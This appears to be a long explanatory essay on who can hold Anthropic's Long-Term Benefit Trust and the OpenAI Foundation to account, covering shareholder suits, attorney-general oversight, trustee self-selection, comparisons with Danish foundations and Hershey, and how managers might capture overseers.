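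Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the trustees one more specific duty. Sharma reports that the chief executive and a designated officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. But both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report when the company's case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose much the same danger. This is an exception, because the Trust generally can't hold up a release. Sharma asks who would make sure that the company obtained the approval before it proceeded. The requirement comes from a company policy, which is easier to change than a charter or a trust agreement, and a right to enforce the trust agreement wouldn't obviously cover it.

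### Suing the directors instead

A shareholder who can't sue the trustees may still be able to sue the directors the trustees chose. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors of a public benefit corporation balance profit, the interests of the people affected and the public benefit. Under the Delaware statute, directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct.

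The shareholders must also own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2 percent or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less.

Anthropic's listing greatly reduced the stake shareholders need to bring a case. Two percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion is $30 billion, while $2 million is one fifteen-thousandth of that, or 24,097 shares at the offer price of $83. Two hundred people with $10,000 of stock each could now sue together. Because the law uses the market value on the day of the suit, the number of shares required falls as the price rises, and at $100 a share it would be 20,000.

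OpenAI hasn't listed its shares, so the 2 percent rule still applies to OpenAI Group. Based on the value of the Foundation's stake in October 2025, the whole company was worth $500 billion, so the minimum stake was $10 billion. A stock market listing would cut OpenAI's minimum to $2 million too.

Meeting the minimum is only the start. Shareholders who sue on the company's behalf must have owned stock when the directors made the decision, so people who bought in Anthropic's offering generally can't attack earlier ones in this way. They must also ask the board to bring the case itself, or show why asking would be pointless. And if they get that far, the law protects directors well. The statute treats directors as having done their duty if three things are true:

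- They informed themselves before deciding.
- They had no conflicting personal interest. Owning the company's stock doesn't count as one by itself.
- The decision was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

A ruling from July 2026 shows how much protection this gives. The case concerned MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. When it ran short of money in early 2025, two of its main lenders, both investment funds, offered a rescue. Under the deal, they could convert their loans into shares at $2.25 each, far below the price in the company's last funding round, and would end up owning 85 percent of the company. A committee of independent directors approved the deal without a shareholder vote. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee's adviser had barely looked for a better offer.

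The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, according to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026). The plaintiffs accepted that the committee members had no conflict of interest. Their complaint objected only to the price and did not mention the students or the company's public purpose. The judge held that plaintiffs who call directors uninformed must plead that the directors unreasonably failed to learn about all three of the interests directors have to balance. To win a challenge to the substance of the decision, plaintiffs must prove waste, meaning a deal so one-sided that no reasonable person would agree to it.

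This ruling could make it harder to sue over safety. Taken literally, it would protect directors who studied the revenue forecast closely and never looked at the safety tests, because they were well informed about one of the three interests. A later court might read it more generously, since the MPower plaintiffs cared only about money and the judge didn't have to consider directors who had neglected the mission. Even then, the directors in the invented case would probably win, because refusing the safety team its extra two months isn't waste, even if many people would call it reckless.

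The law also allows a company's charter to spare directors from paying damages when they balance the three interests badly but have no conflict of interest. Shareholders would then mainly seek a court order to stop or reverse a decision. Such an order is most useful before a model is released, but outsiders rarely know at that stage that there is a decision to challenge.

### Why these suits miss the trustees

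The balancing duty falls on directors because they run the company. Anthropic's trustees have no authority to run it, as Popular AI noted. In company law they are shareholders with an unusual vote, and shareholders can generally vote as they like, even unwisely.

Delaware makes a partial exception for a shareholder who controls a company. A definition its legislature adopted in 2025 includes anyone entitled to choose a majority of the board, which seems to cover the Trust. But a controlling shareholder's duties are mostly duties not to exploit the company or the other shareholders, for example by selling the company a factory at an inflated price. Trustees with no financial stake have much less opportunity for that kind of abuse, and a controlling shareholder who is merely careless doesn't have to pay damages.

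One advantage of the overlap between OpenAI's two boards is that shareholders with a big enough stake can sue the nine shared directors in their role at OpenAI Group, for example over a release that the Group's board approved. They couldn't use the same claim to make the Foundation replace anyone.

### The Foundation answers to two attorneys general

A charity exists for people who are too numerous or too loosely defined to act for themselves, such as the sick, the poor or, in OpenAI's case, everyone. If each of them could sue, the charity might spend its money on lawyers and face contradictory demands. So the law gives the power to sue to one official, the state's attorney general, and mostly denies it to the public. Similarly, in Denmark a state authority supervises the foundations that own companies.

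The attorneys general of Delaware and California both oversee the OpenAI Foundation, because it is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and assets in California. Either can demand records, sue to recover misused assets and ask a court to remove directors. In California, the attorney general has ten years to sue over a breach, longer than private plaintiffs usually get. But attorneys general aren't supposed to replace the directors' judgment with their own. If the directors honestly and carefully decided that a release served the mission, an attorney general's disagreement alone would not be grounds for a case.

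Nobody has comparable authority over the Trust. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke a corporation's charter for serious abuse, but using that power to correct four trustees would threaten all of Anthropic.

The two attorneys general used their position in October 2025, when OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring. Kathleen Jennings of Delaware issued a statement of no objection with conditions attached, and Rob Bonta of California signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. The Foundation's power to appoint the Group's directors, its safety committee's power to halt a release and the mission-only rule for safety decisions all became commitments to these officials. So did several other terms:

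- The Group keeps the same mission as the Foundation.
- The chair of the safety committee stays off the Group's board but can observe the board's meetings.
- The Foundation had one year to have at least two directors who don't serve on the Group's board.
- OpenAI gives the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

California also obtained promises that OpenAI would remain in the state and would keep working to reduce the risks its products pose to teenagers.

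Unlike the Trust, the Foundation has made commitments to public officials who can take it to court. The condition with a deadline had a visible effect when Paul Christiano joined. The condition on safety decisions is harder to enforce, because an attorney general would need to know what the directors were thinking when they approved a model, and few state lawyers can judge a dangerous-capability test without expert help.

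The conditions could also change. The commentator Fried told Fortune (2026) in June that OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement made little difference, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. Fried was more worried about the stock market listing. If investors valued the company less because of its structure, it wouldn't be surprising if OpenAI went back and asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general and could vote them out for agreeing. But few voters choose an attorney general over the handling of one charity, and people elsewhere have no vote.

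### Donors and dissenting directors

The general public can't sue the Foundation, but a few private people may be able to. California's attorney general can authorize someone to sue in the state's name, and a charity's directors can sue their colleagues for breach of charitable trust. The state's supreme court ruled in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that a director who has sued can continue the case even if the others vote her off the board. If this rule covers OpenAI, then Christiano or Zico Kolter, the two directors who serve only the Foundation, could start a case that the other nine could not end by removing them. But a court might apply Delaware law instead, because the nonprofit is incorporated there.

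The best-known private challenge came from Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated tens of millions of dollars to it in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company and Sam Altman in federal court. Musk argued that he had given the money to a nonprofit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit, and that OpenAI had broken this charitable trust by turning itself into a business. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring in advance, because Musk hadn't shown that he was likely to win. But she later let the charitable trust claim go to trial, despite OpenAI's objection that Musk had no standing to bring it.

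Musk lost his case in May 2026. An advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. Musk said he would appeal.

The case helps other donors a little, because it suggests that someone who gave money for a specific purpose can get a hearing even after the attorneys general have settled with the charity. It doesn't help people who only use ChatGPT or worry about it. It also shows the weakness of relying on donors to protect a mission. By the time of the trial, Musk owned a competing AI company, so OpenAI could present the case as an attack by a rival.

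People injured by an AI model can sue the company that made it, whether or not they own shares, and the lawsuit can be expensive for the company. But it comes after the harm, and it concerns the product, not the trustees' decision to keep the directors who released it.

### Overruling the Trust by vote

Some people can outvote the trustees or change the rules without going to court. Morley and colleagues called the stockholders' power to amend the original Trust without the trustees a "failsafe". The supermajority required was to grow as the technology became more powerful and the company learned from experience. However, loops found no such override in the charter in force just before the listing. That charter required the Trust's own consent, as well as large majorities of other shareholders, to turn the Trust's Class T share into ordinary stock, so any override had to be in the trust agreement.

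If an attempt requires a supermajority of the general vote, the founders can now block it, because everyone else together has only 49.9 percent. The founders may not be able to succeed alone, however. On Mowshowitz's reading, they would need the support of the employees, whose Class E shares Anthropic allows to vote only on certain matters.

One of those matters is the Trust's fourth seat on the board. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can refuse the Trust's choice for one designated seat and send the decision to an employee vote. It can do the same if the Trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee. The Trust has four of the seven board seats, so this one gives it a majority. Without it, the trustees can freely choose three directors, the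 same number as the founders.

There is a reasonable case for the arrangement. Without it, four trustees who made a terrible choice could take control of the company and nobody could stop them. Anthropic's employees also know more about AI safety than almost any other electorate. But they own stock and work for the managers whom the director would oversee. Rijo adds that they lose their voting shares if they go to work for a competitor.

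The filing allows for the Trust's disappearance. KSL reports that if someone not bound by the mission came to hold the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. Shareholders with $2 million of stock could then try to enforce those provisions in court, but they would face the same difficulties as the MPower plaintiffs.

The people who can outvote the trustees are founders, employees and investors, and none of them represents the public. Two charities also own Anthropic stock, but Rijo found that they have irrevocably given their votes to Dario Amodei.

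## What happens when trustees choose their own successors?

Court cases and shareholder votes can affect the trustees only in unusual circumstances. Ordinarily, the other trustees decide whether a trustee stays and who replaces her. The Foundation's board works the same way, as do the boards of many American charities and private universities. Harvard's main governing board has chosen its own members since the seventeenth century, although a second board, which alumni now elect, must approve each choice.

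### The case for letting trustees choose

An investor who wants Anthropic to release its models faster can buy shares and complain to the chief executive, but she has no vote on who joins the Trust. A politician who is angry with the company can't appoint trustees either. This protection matters more because trustees serve for only a year at a time. If outsiders made the appointments, they could replace all five trustees within twelve months, and the new trustees could replace most of the board soon afterwards.

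Sitting trustees also know the job, having seen which colleagues read the briefing papers, what expertise is missing and how hard managers press the trustees. When members join one at a time, each newcomer can learn from people who were there for the last dispute. The job also tends to attract people who care about the mission, since it won't make them rich. Anthropic pays its trustees only for their time (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*). Trustees who accepted those terms may look for the same commitment in their successors.

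Anthropic's trustees have to consider the views of the company's directors and chief executive when they choose a successor, so the choice isn't entirely theirs. When Fontaine joined the Trust, Anthropic quoted him on his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei as well as with the Trust's team. A candidate has an innocent reason for such meetings, since she wants to know whether the company's managers will take her advice. The meetings also let managers form a view of the people who will oversee them.

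### How self-selection goes wrong

People choosing a new colleague usually start with people they know or people their friends recommend, and they tend to see good judgment in those who reason as they do. A board of economists, for example, will readily see the merits of another economist. The board can become narrower in outlook with each appointment even if everyone acts in good faith, and the members may not notice because everyone they consult agrees with them.

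A board can also drift from its founding purpose. Henry Ford II, a grandson of the carmaker, resigned from the Ford Foundation's board in 1976, complaining that capitalism had paid for the foundation but that he saw little recognition of this in anything it did. The trustees hadn't broken any rule. They had chosen successors who seemed sensible to them, and over a few decades the foundation had moved a long way from the family that created it. Many people think the change was for the better. But such drift would be even harder to detect at an AI company, where the purpose is as broad as benefiting humanity.

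Empty seats are a more mundane problem. An ordinary company's shareholders vote on directors at the annual meeting, but a self-perpetuating board may have no deadline for filling a seat, and its remaining members gain power by waiting. When a board of five falls to three, any two members are a majority and can choose the next member over the third's objection.

Removal is the other weak point. A trustee who is lazy or too close to management stays as long as her colleagues renew her term. They have reasons to do so, since they may like her and she will soon vote on their renewals.

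### Nine trustees in three years

The Trust has existed long enough for some of this to show in its record.

| Trustee | Served | Main position on joining | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | September 2023 to present | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | Still serving, as chair |
| Jason Matheny | September to December 2023 | Chief executive, RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | To avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work |
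| Paul Christiano | September 2023 to April 2024 | Founder, Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety | To lead safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | September 2023 to January 2026 | Chief executive, Evidence Action, a global health charity | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | September 2023 to January 2026 | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US, a group of effective altruist charities | End of term |
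| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 to present | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Joined Anthropic's staff |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 to present | Economist at the Brookings Institution, former chair of the Federal Reserve | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 to present | Astrophysicist and former dean of science at Harvard | Still serving |

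The Trust had all five members only for its first three months. Counting from the month of each announcement, it then had one empty seat for a total of 13 months and two empty seats for 22 months. Between September 2023 and November 2026, seats were empty for 57 of a possible 190 seat-months, or 30 percent.

Matheny's seat was the first to become vacant, and 18 months passed before Fontaine joined. If each newcomer took the seat that had been empty longest, the next three seats were empty for 21, six and nine months. The trustees have therefore become quicker at finding people, though they have also had more seats to fill.

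The Trust had two empty seats for 22 months, so two of its three remaining members could choose a new trustee. Shah is the only one of the original five still there. He has been in office for all four later appointments, and nobody else has taken part in more than three. He may have used this influence well, but much has depended on who happened to stay in a body meant to represent humanity's interests.

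Some of the delay has reasonable explanations. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's board spent a year searching for and interviewing the first five trustees. Many people who understand AI safety work for an AI company, own shares in one or depend on one for research funding, which rules them out. A careful body might also prefer to leave a seat empty rather than appoint a bad trustee. But the waits of 18 and 21 months were longer than even that first search, and during most of that time the Trust had neither of the members who knew most about dangerous technology. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the delays broke any rule, because the trust agreement was still secret.

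### The directors' seats also stayed open

The Trust has also been slow to fill seats on Anthropic's board. In 2023, Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, or sooner if the company reached funding milestones. Time magazine reported in May 2024 that the milestones had brought the dates forward. The Trust could already choose one of five directors, and would be able to choose two from July and three from November.

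The Trust used its right to a first board seat to appoint Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent. It appointed Reed Hastings in May 2025, about ten months after gaining the right to a second seat. Chris Liddell joined in February 2026, 15 months after the date for the third. Daniela Amodei seems to have stayed in that third seat in the meantime. If so, a founder held a seat that the trustees were meant to fill.

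When Vas Narasimhan joined the board on April 14, 2026, his appointment gave the Trust four of the seven seats. This first majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps stepped down on May 22. In October, loops was still urging the trustees to fill the seat.

A missing director does more harm on Anthropic's board than on most. The chief executive could break ties, so each month of delay in filling a seat left more power with the person whom the Trust's directors are supposed to oversee. Anthropic can fairly say, however, that the Trust reached its majority well before the 2027 deadline, and nobody has shown that an empty seat changed a decision.

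### From AI safety to economics and physics

Two of the first five trustees, Christiano and Matheny, had spent years working on the dangers of new technology. Christiano was a leading researcher in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Matheny had directed a US intelligence agency's research arm and founded a center at Georgetown University on security and emerging technology. Both had left by April 2024, and their replacements have come from defense policy, law, economics and astrophysics.

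Anthropic (2026) presented the wider mix of backgrounds as deliberate when it announced Cuéllar's appointment. The company argued that its trustees need to understand fields such as global health and international security because AI will affect them as well as technology and business. Shah added that AI was becoming a defining factor in geopolitical competition. Anthropic (2026) made a similar case for Bernanke, arguing that his research on banking panics and experience of the 2008 crisis could help the company anticipate how AI will affect jobs and economies.

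This argument is stronger than it may seem. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and a person can judge a director's independence without knowing how to train a neural network. Bernanke ran an institution that supervised banks, which, like AI companies, have reasons to play down their risks. He also isn't complacent about AI. He recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares arguing that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone.

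The original group was also narrow in its own way. Christiano and Robinson both came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to it. Bahl's charity had received large grants on GiveWell's recommendation. Several of Anthropic's founders had links to the same movement. On this reading, the company's board relied most on its own circle when it made its choices in 2023, and the trustees have since searched more widely.

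Mowshowitz's complaint that the Trust isn't an AI safety body reflects the other reading. Trustees who received an alarming report on a new model would have to decide whether the tests were sound and whether two more months would make any difference. They could hire advisers or ask the company's researchers to explain, but a fellow trustee who had spent a career on such questions would be more likely to notice what the report had left out.

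Famous trustees can also reassure investors. 杨, in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, suggests that recruiting Bernanke may have been a way to signal sound governance before the stock market listing. A famous trustee can also be tougher, since he has a reputation to lose and doesn't need the job. But the qualities that reassure investors don't always help a trustee understand a safety report.

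The four appointments so far fit both readings, because the trustees widened the group but also let its technical knowledge lapse. The safety specialists, Christiano and Matheny, left voluntarily, and their colleagues replaced them, one vacancy at a time, with people from other fields. The four new members still have similar backgrounds, having built their careers largely in elite American institutions. The trustees could easily answer the criticism about lost technical knowledge by appointing a safety specialist to the empty fifth seat, if they can find one without a conflict of interest.

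### OpenAI's board since November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board has a longer and rougher history of choosing its own members. Three of its nine directors left during 2023, and the New York Times later reported that the remaining six couldn't agree on replacements. Because those seats were empty, four votes were enough to dismiss Sam Altman on November 17, instead of the five that a board of nine would have needed.

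*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how Altman returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board still formally chose its own successors, but the outgoing directors negotiated the new membership with Altman, whom they had just dismissed, while nearly all of the staff were threatening to quit. A rule that outsiders can't appoint board members offers little protection if outsiders can make the sitting members resign.

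The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, the only one left of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. After more than three months at that size, the board reappointed Altman as a director in March 2024, added three others and kept growing. Eleven new people have joined since the dismissal, and two of them have left. Fidji Simo took an executive job at OpenAI, and Summers resigned in November 2025 after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

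The Foundation has no fixed number of seats like the Trust's five, so its vacancies can't be counted in the same way, but the change in expertise is easier to compare. Two of the departing directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked on AI governance or belonged to groups concerned with AI risk. Their successors came mostly from business, finance, law and national security, which critics took as a sign that the mission had lost. OpenAI could answer that a board that had just failed to manage a crisis needed people with experience running large organizations.

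Since then, the Foundation has moved somewhat in the opposite direction from the Trust. In August 2024 it appointed Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who studies how to make AI models robust, and in September 2026, shortly before the attorneys general's deadline, it appointed Christiano. No outsider has set the Trust a similar deadline for its fifth seat.

### Companies that foundations have owned for decades

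Three years is too short to judge how a self-perpetuating board will behave. Northern Europe has a longer record. Foundations there control some very large companies, including the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk in Denmark, and the engineering company Bosch in Germany. Denmark alone has more than a thousand of these enterprise foundations. Typically, a founder gives the controlling shares to a foundation and can't take them back. The foundation has a charter but no owners, and its board members often choose their own successors.

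Economists would normally expect this to go badly, because the board members don't get rich if the company does well, nobody can buy the foundation and replace them, and shareholders can't vote them out. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has spent much of his career testing whether these companies perform worse as a result.

In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996), Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies among Denmark's largest businesses did no worse than family-owned companies or companies with many small shareholders. Thomsen and Caspar Rose found a similar result for companies listed on the Copenhagen stock exchange in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), using risk-adjusted share returns, accounting profits and market value.

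*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn, compared foundation-owned companies with other Danish companies and found that foundations were much less likely than other owners to give up ownership. Their companies also borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer. Advocates of foundation ownership often cite the group's research for the claim that about 60 percent of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10 percent of other companies.

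These results are evidence against the view that a company without ordinary owners must decay, but they are less useful for judging whether such companies keep to their missions. A company can be profitable, stable and old without doing what its founder wanted. Low turnover among managers might mean that foundations are patient, or that they are slow to dismiss people who are failing. Companies also often disappear because someone buys them, so a foundation that won't sell its company will make it survive longer, whether or not a sale would have been better for customers and staff.

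In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann, a Yale law professor, and Thomsen studied 113 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008 to try to explain why some do better than others. They measured "managerial distance", which is greater when the foundation's board is more separate from the people who run the company, for instance because fewer people serve in both. Companies with more distance performed better.

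Their explanation is that distance makes foundation directors behave like owners. A director who sits only on the foundation's board sees the company from outside, mainly through its results, and can ask why profits have fallen. A director who also helps run the company has to judge decisions she took part in, and may come to care about the company's size or traditions more than its performance. Good companies might also find it easier to allow distance, so the study doesn't prove that separating the boards would improve a weak company.

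By this measure, Anthropic's arrangement looks better than OpenAI's overlapping boards. But Hansmann and Thomsen measured financial performance. The distance that helps a foundation notice falling profits could make it harder to notice a careless safety test, which doesn't appear in the accounts.

All of these studies face a selection problem, because founders don't pick companies at random to give to a foundation. They tend to give away businesses that are already successful, often after decades of growth, and the founders are unusual people who cared what happened after their deaths. A brewery that was well run in 1880 might have lasted under any owner. Researchers can compare companies of similar size in the same industry, but they can't measure everything that led a founder to choose foundation ownership.

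The foundations also differ from the two AI bodies. Most own a valuable stake in their company and depend on its dividends, so they have a financial reason to watch it closely. The OpenAI Foundation has such a reason too, but the Trust doesn't. Some Danish foundations also don't choose all of their own directors. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the Carlsberg Foundation's board, and employees elect some directors at other foundations. A public authority also supervises Danish foundations.

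A Danish enterprise foundation's board may choose its own successors, but a government agency, the Danish Business Authority, supervises it. Under Denmark's law on enterprise foundations, the authority checks that the board follows the law and the foundation's charter. It can demand information and remove a director who has seriously neglected her duties. The board needs the authority's consent to change the charter or to take any extraordinary step that might make the charter impossible to follow. The authority doesn't judge whether the board's commercial decisions are wise.

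### Novo Nordisk: a foundation replaces the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation showed in 2025 how quickly such a body can act. Through a holding company, it owns about 28 percent of Novo Nordisk's capital and has about 77 percent of the votes. The diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy had briefly made Novo Nordisk the most valuable company in Europe. By the autumn of 2025, it was losing customers to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its shares had fallen by more than half since their peak in the summer of 2024. The company had already replaced its chief executive and announced 9,000 job cuts.

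The Foundation wanted new directors too. The company's board, under its chair Helge Lund, proposed to add some people with new skills and keep others for continuity, but the Foundation wanted a much bigger change. They couldn't agree, and on October 21 the company announced that Lund and six other independent directors would leave. Only one of the eight shareholder-elected directors would remain, and he ran the Foundation's holding company. Shareholders approved the new board on November 14. The Foundation held 77 percent of the votes, enough to carry the decision alone.

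The Novo Nordisk Foundation nominated its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to chair Novo Nordisk's board as well. He had been the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016. His supporters could point out that he knew the company better than almost anyone and that it needed to move fast. Some investors and governance specialists disliked having one man chair both boards. Hansmann and Thomsen's research suggests their concern was reasonable, because a foundation will find it harder to judge the company's chair from a distance when he also chairs the foundation.

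The Danish Business Authority couldn't settle this argument. It makes sure that the Foundation keeps to the law and its charter, which includes providing a stable basis for the companies it controls. As a controlling shareholder, the Foundation was entitled to use its votes to replace directors who it thought were too slow. The authority would have had grounds to step in if the Foundation had tried to give up control of Novo Nordisk against its charter, or if directors had used their position to enrich themselves.

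The episode is evidence against the common criticism that self-perpetuating bodies are too comfortable to use their power. The Novo Nordisk Foundation removed nearly a whole board within weeks, while the company was in public difficulty and over the objections of respected directors. But it acted over lost sales and a falling share price, which were visible to everyone and directly reduced its own wealth. The Trust would have to act on a danger that might never materialize, based on confidential tests, when the company was probably doing very well. The Novo Nordisk case is therefore better evidence that trustees can replace a board than that they will do so for safety reasons.

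It also left the Foundation's position unchanged. The outside shareholders had 23 percent of the votes, so they couldn't remove the people who had replaced the directors, even if replacing them turned out to be a mistake.

### Hershey: the state steps in

The closest American example to these arrangements is the Hershey trust. Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine, who had no children, created it in 1909 to run a school for orphan boys in Pennsylvania. He later gave it most of his fortune, including control of his chocolate business. The school now educates about 2,000 boys and girls from poor families. The Hershey Trust Company manages the trust's money, and its directors choose their own successors.

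By 2002, the trust had 77 percent of the votes in Hershey Foods, and the company's shares made up more than half of the trust's assets. Financial advisers generally consider it reckless to keep so much in one company. The state attorney general's office had encouraged the trustees to diversify, and they decided to sell. When the news came out in July, residents, workers and former pupils protested, fearing that a buyer would close factories and that the town of Hershey would lose the company it was named after.

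Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running for governor that year. He asked a local court to stop the sale because it would harm the community, and in September a judge temporarily blocked it. The trustees had two serious offers, $12.5 billion from the chewing gum company Wrigley and a lower joint bid from Nestlé and Cadbury. On September 17, they voted 10 to 7 to call off the sale. The state legislature then passed a law requiring trustees in such cases to consider the effect on the community and notify the attorney general before selling control.

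In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff measured the cost of blocking the Hershey sale. They compared the company's share price with the price they would have expected from movements in the wider market. The announcement of a possible sale raised the shares by more than 25 percent, and the cancellation lowered them by nearly 12 percent. Klick and Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including about $850 million belonging to the school's trust. They concluded that Fisher's intervention had hurt the children the trust exists to help.

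Their method measures what investors would have gained, but not what the town would have lost or whether Milton Hershey would have minded. The shares did well afterwards. Wrigley had offered $89 a share, or $44.50 after adjusting for a later stock split. In 2016, the food company Mondelez offered $107, and the trust again kept control. The second offer was about 140 percent higher than the first, before counting dividends, which is roughly what the American stock market as a whole returned over the same period. So keeping the company doesn't seem to have cost the school much, although the school carried far more risk than it needed to.

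It isn't obvious which side was faithful to Hershey. The trustees who wanted to sell were putting the school first, as the trust deed told them to, while their opponents were defending the town he had built around his factory. A board can follow a founder's written instructions and still drift from his wishes, which is a warning for companies that put a single sentence about humanity in their charters.

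Later scandals were easier to judge. In 2006, the trustees spent about $12 million of the school's money, well above the appraised value, on a struggling golf course whose owners included the chocolate company's chief executive at the time. In 2011, Robert Reese, a former president of the trust company, went to court to accuse his fellow directors of misusing their positions. The attorney general's office investigated the golf course and other matters for more than two years. It found no grounds for charges, but in 2013 it made the directors accept limits on their pay and stricter conflict-of-interest rules.

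Three years later, the office decided that the directors weren't keeping to the agreement and sought to remove several of them. The trust company settled in July 2016. Several long-serving directors agreed to leave, and the attorney general won the right to advance notice of new candidates. By then, Pennsylvania had been intervening in the board's affairs for 14 years.

Hershey's directors had a written purpose, a controlling stake, and no outsider who could pack the board, which is nearly everything that is supposed to make a mission last. They still needed outside correction. The state attorney general blocked a defensible sale in an election year, and his successors later dealt with the directors' conflicts of interest. California's and Delaware's attorneys general could play a similar role at the OpenAI Foundation, but the Trust has no such public supervisor.

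## How can managers or investors capture the trustees?

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A shop owner has the formal authority to choose what her shop sells. If her manager knows the customers and she doesn't, she will usually stock whatever he recommends, so he has the real authority without having to bribe or deceive her.

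The Trust and the Foundation have formal authority over most or all of their companies' directors. Managers and investors could take real authority from them in several ways, most of them legal and some of them friendly. But this shows only that capture is possible. To show that it has happened, a critic would have to identify a decision that trustees made, or avoided making, because of managers' or investors' influence. Opportunities for capture are easy to find at both companies, but there is much less proof that it has occurred.

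### Why honest overseers usually say yes

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overseer and a manager each try to find out which of several projects are good. If the overseer finds out, she picks her favorite. If only the manager finds out, he proposes his favorite, and she accepts it if their interests are reasonably close. She does so because choosing blindly could turn out terribly. If neither finds out, no project goes ahead.

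Suppose part-time trustees learn the facts for themselves 10 percent of the time, and full-time managers learn them 90 percent of the time. The trustees then make the real decision in 10 percent of cases. The managers make it in 81 percent, because they know the facts in nine-tenths of the remaining cases. In the other 9 percent, neither group knows the facts and nothing happens. The managers therefore decide about eight times as often as the trustees, even though the trustees have all the formal authority.

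The same logic applies to a committee that can halt releases, as OpenAI's can. Suppose managers propose 100 releases, 90 sound and 10 harmful, and the committee can't tell which are which. A sound release does one unit of good, and a harmful one does five units of damage. Approving everything yields a net gain of 40 (90 minus 50), and blocking everything yields zero, so an honest committee will approve all 100 even though it knows 10 are harmful.

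This result depends on how bad the harm is. If a harmful release does 20 units of damage, approving everything yields 90 minus 200, and the committee should block every release until it knows more. But the committee also needs an estimate of how many releases are harmful, which usually comes from the managers. If they sincerely believe that only one release in 100 is harmful, approving everything seems to yield 99 minus 20, and the committee again approves everything. If the true number is still 10, the managers' honest mistake has reversed the committee's decision.

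### What managers tell their overseers

Before November 2023, OpenAI's board had trouble getting information. Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), recounts that in late 2022 Altman told the directors that an internal safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Hagey also reports that an employee told a director who was leaving a board meeting that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.

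In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Bret Taylor, the chair by then, replied that he was disappointed she kept returning to these matters, and pointed to a law firm's review that had cleared Altman to stay. ChatGPT's success surprised OpenAI's own staff, so managers may not have thought the launch worth a board discussion. Even so, what the board learns depends on what managers decide is important enough to mention.

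Anthropic's trustees depend on managers too. They have a right to advance notice of some company actions, but they still need someone at the company to explain the reasons for them, and the trustees have other jobs. No comparable dispute about information has become public at Anthropic, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred because outsiders have had so little information to examine.

Trustees may be captured even if they have a legal right to see everything. The Federal Reserve's bank examiners had that right before the 2008 crisis. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim interviewed about two dozen people and found that examiners deferred too readily to the banks and were afraid to contradict their colleagues. Examiners often worked inside the banks and needed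 bankers' cooperation to do their jobs, so the banks could win their deference without offering them money. Trustees who admire Anthropic's founders and joined because they believe in the company could come to defer in the same way.

### A part in choosing the overseers

Anthropic's managers have no vote on new trustees, but the trustees consult the company before choosing one. They also notify the board's nominating committee, which includes the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

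Advance notice gives the committee time to object before the trustees vote. Suppose the trustees like two candidates equally, and Amodei mentions that one of them would be difficult to work with. The trustees are free to ignore her, but they need managers to respond to them, and they see no downside to choosing the other candidate. After a few such choices, the Trust could consist of people managers get along with, even though the managers never overruled anyone.

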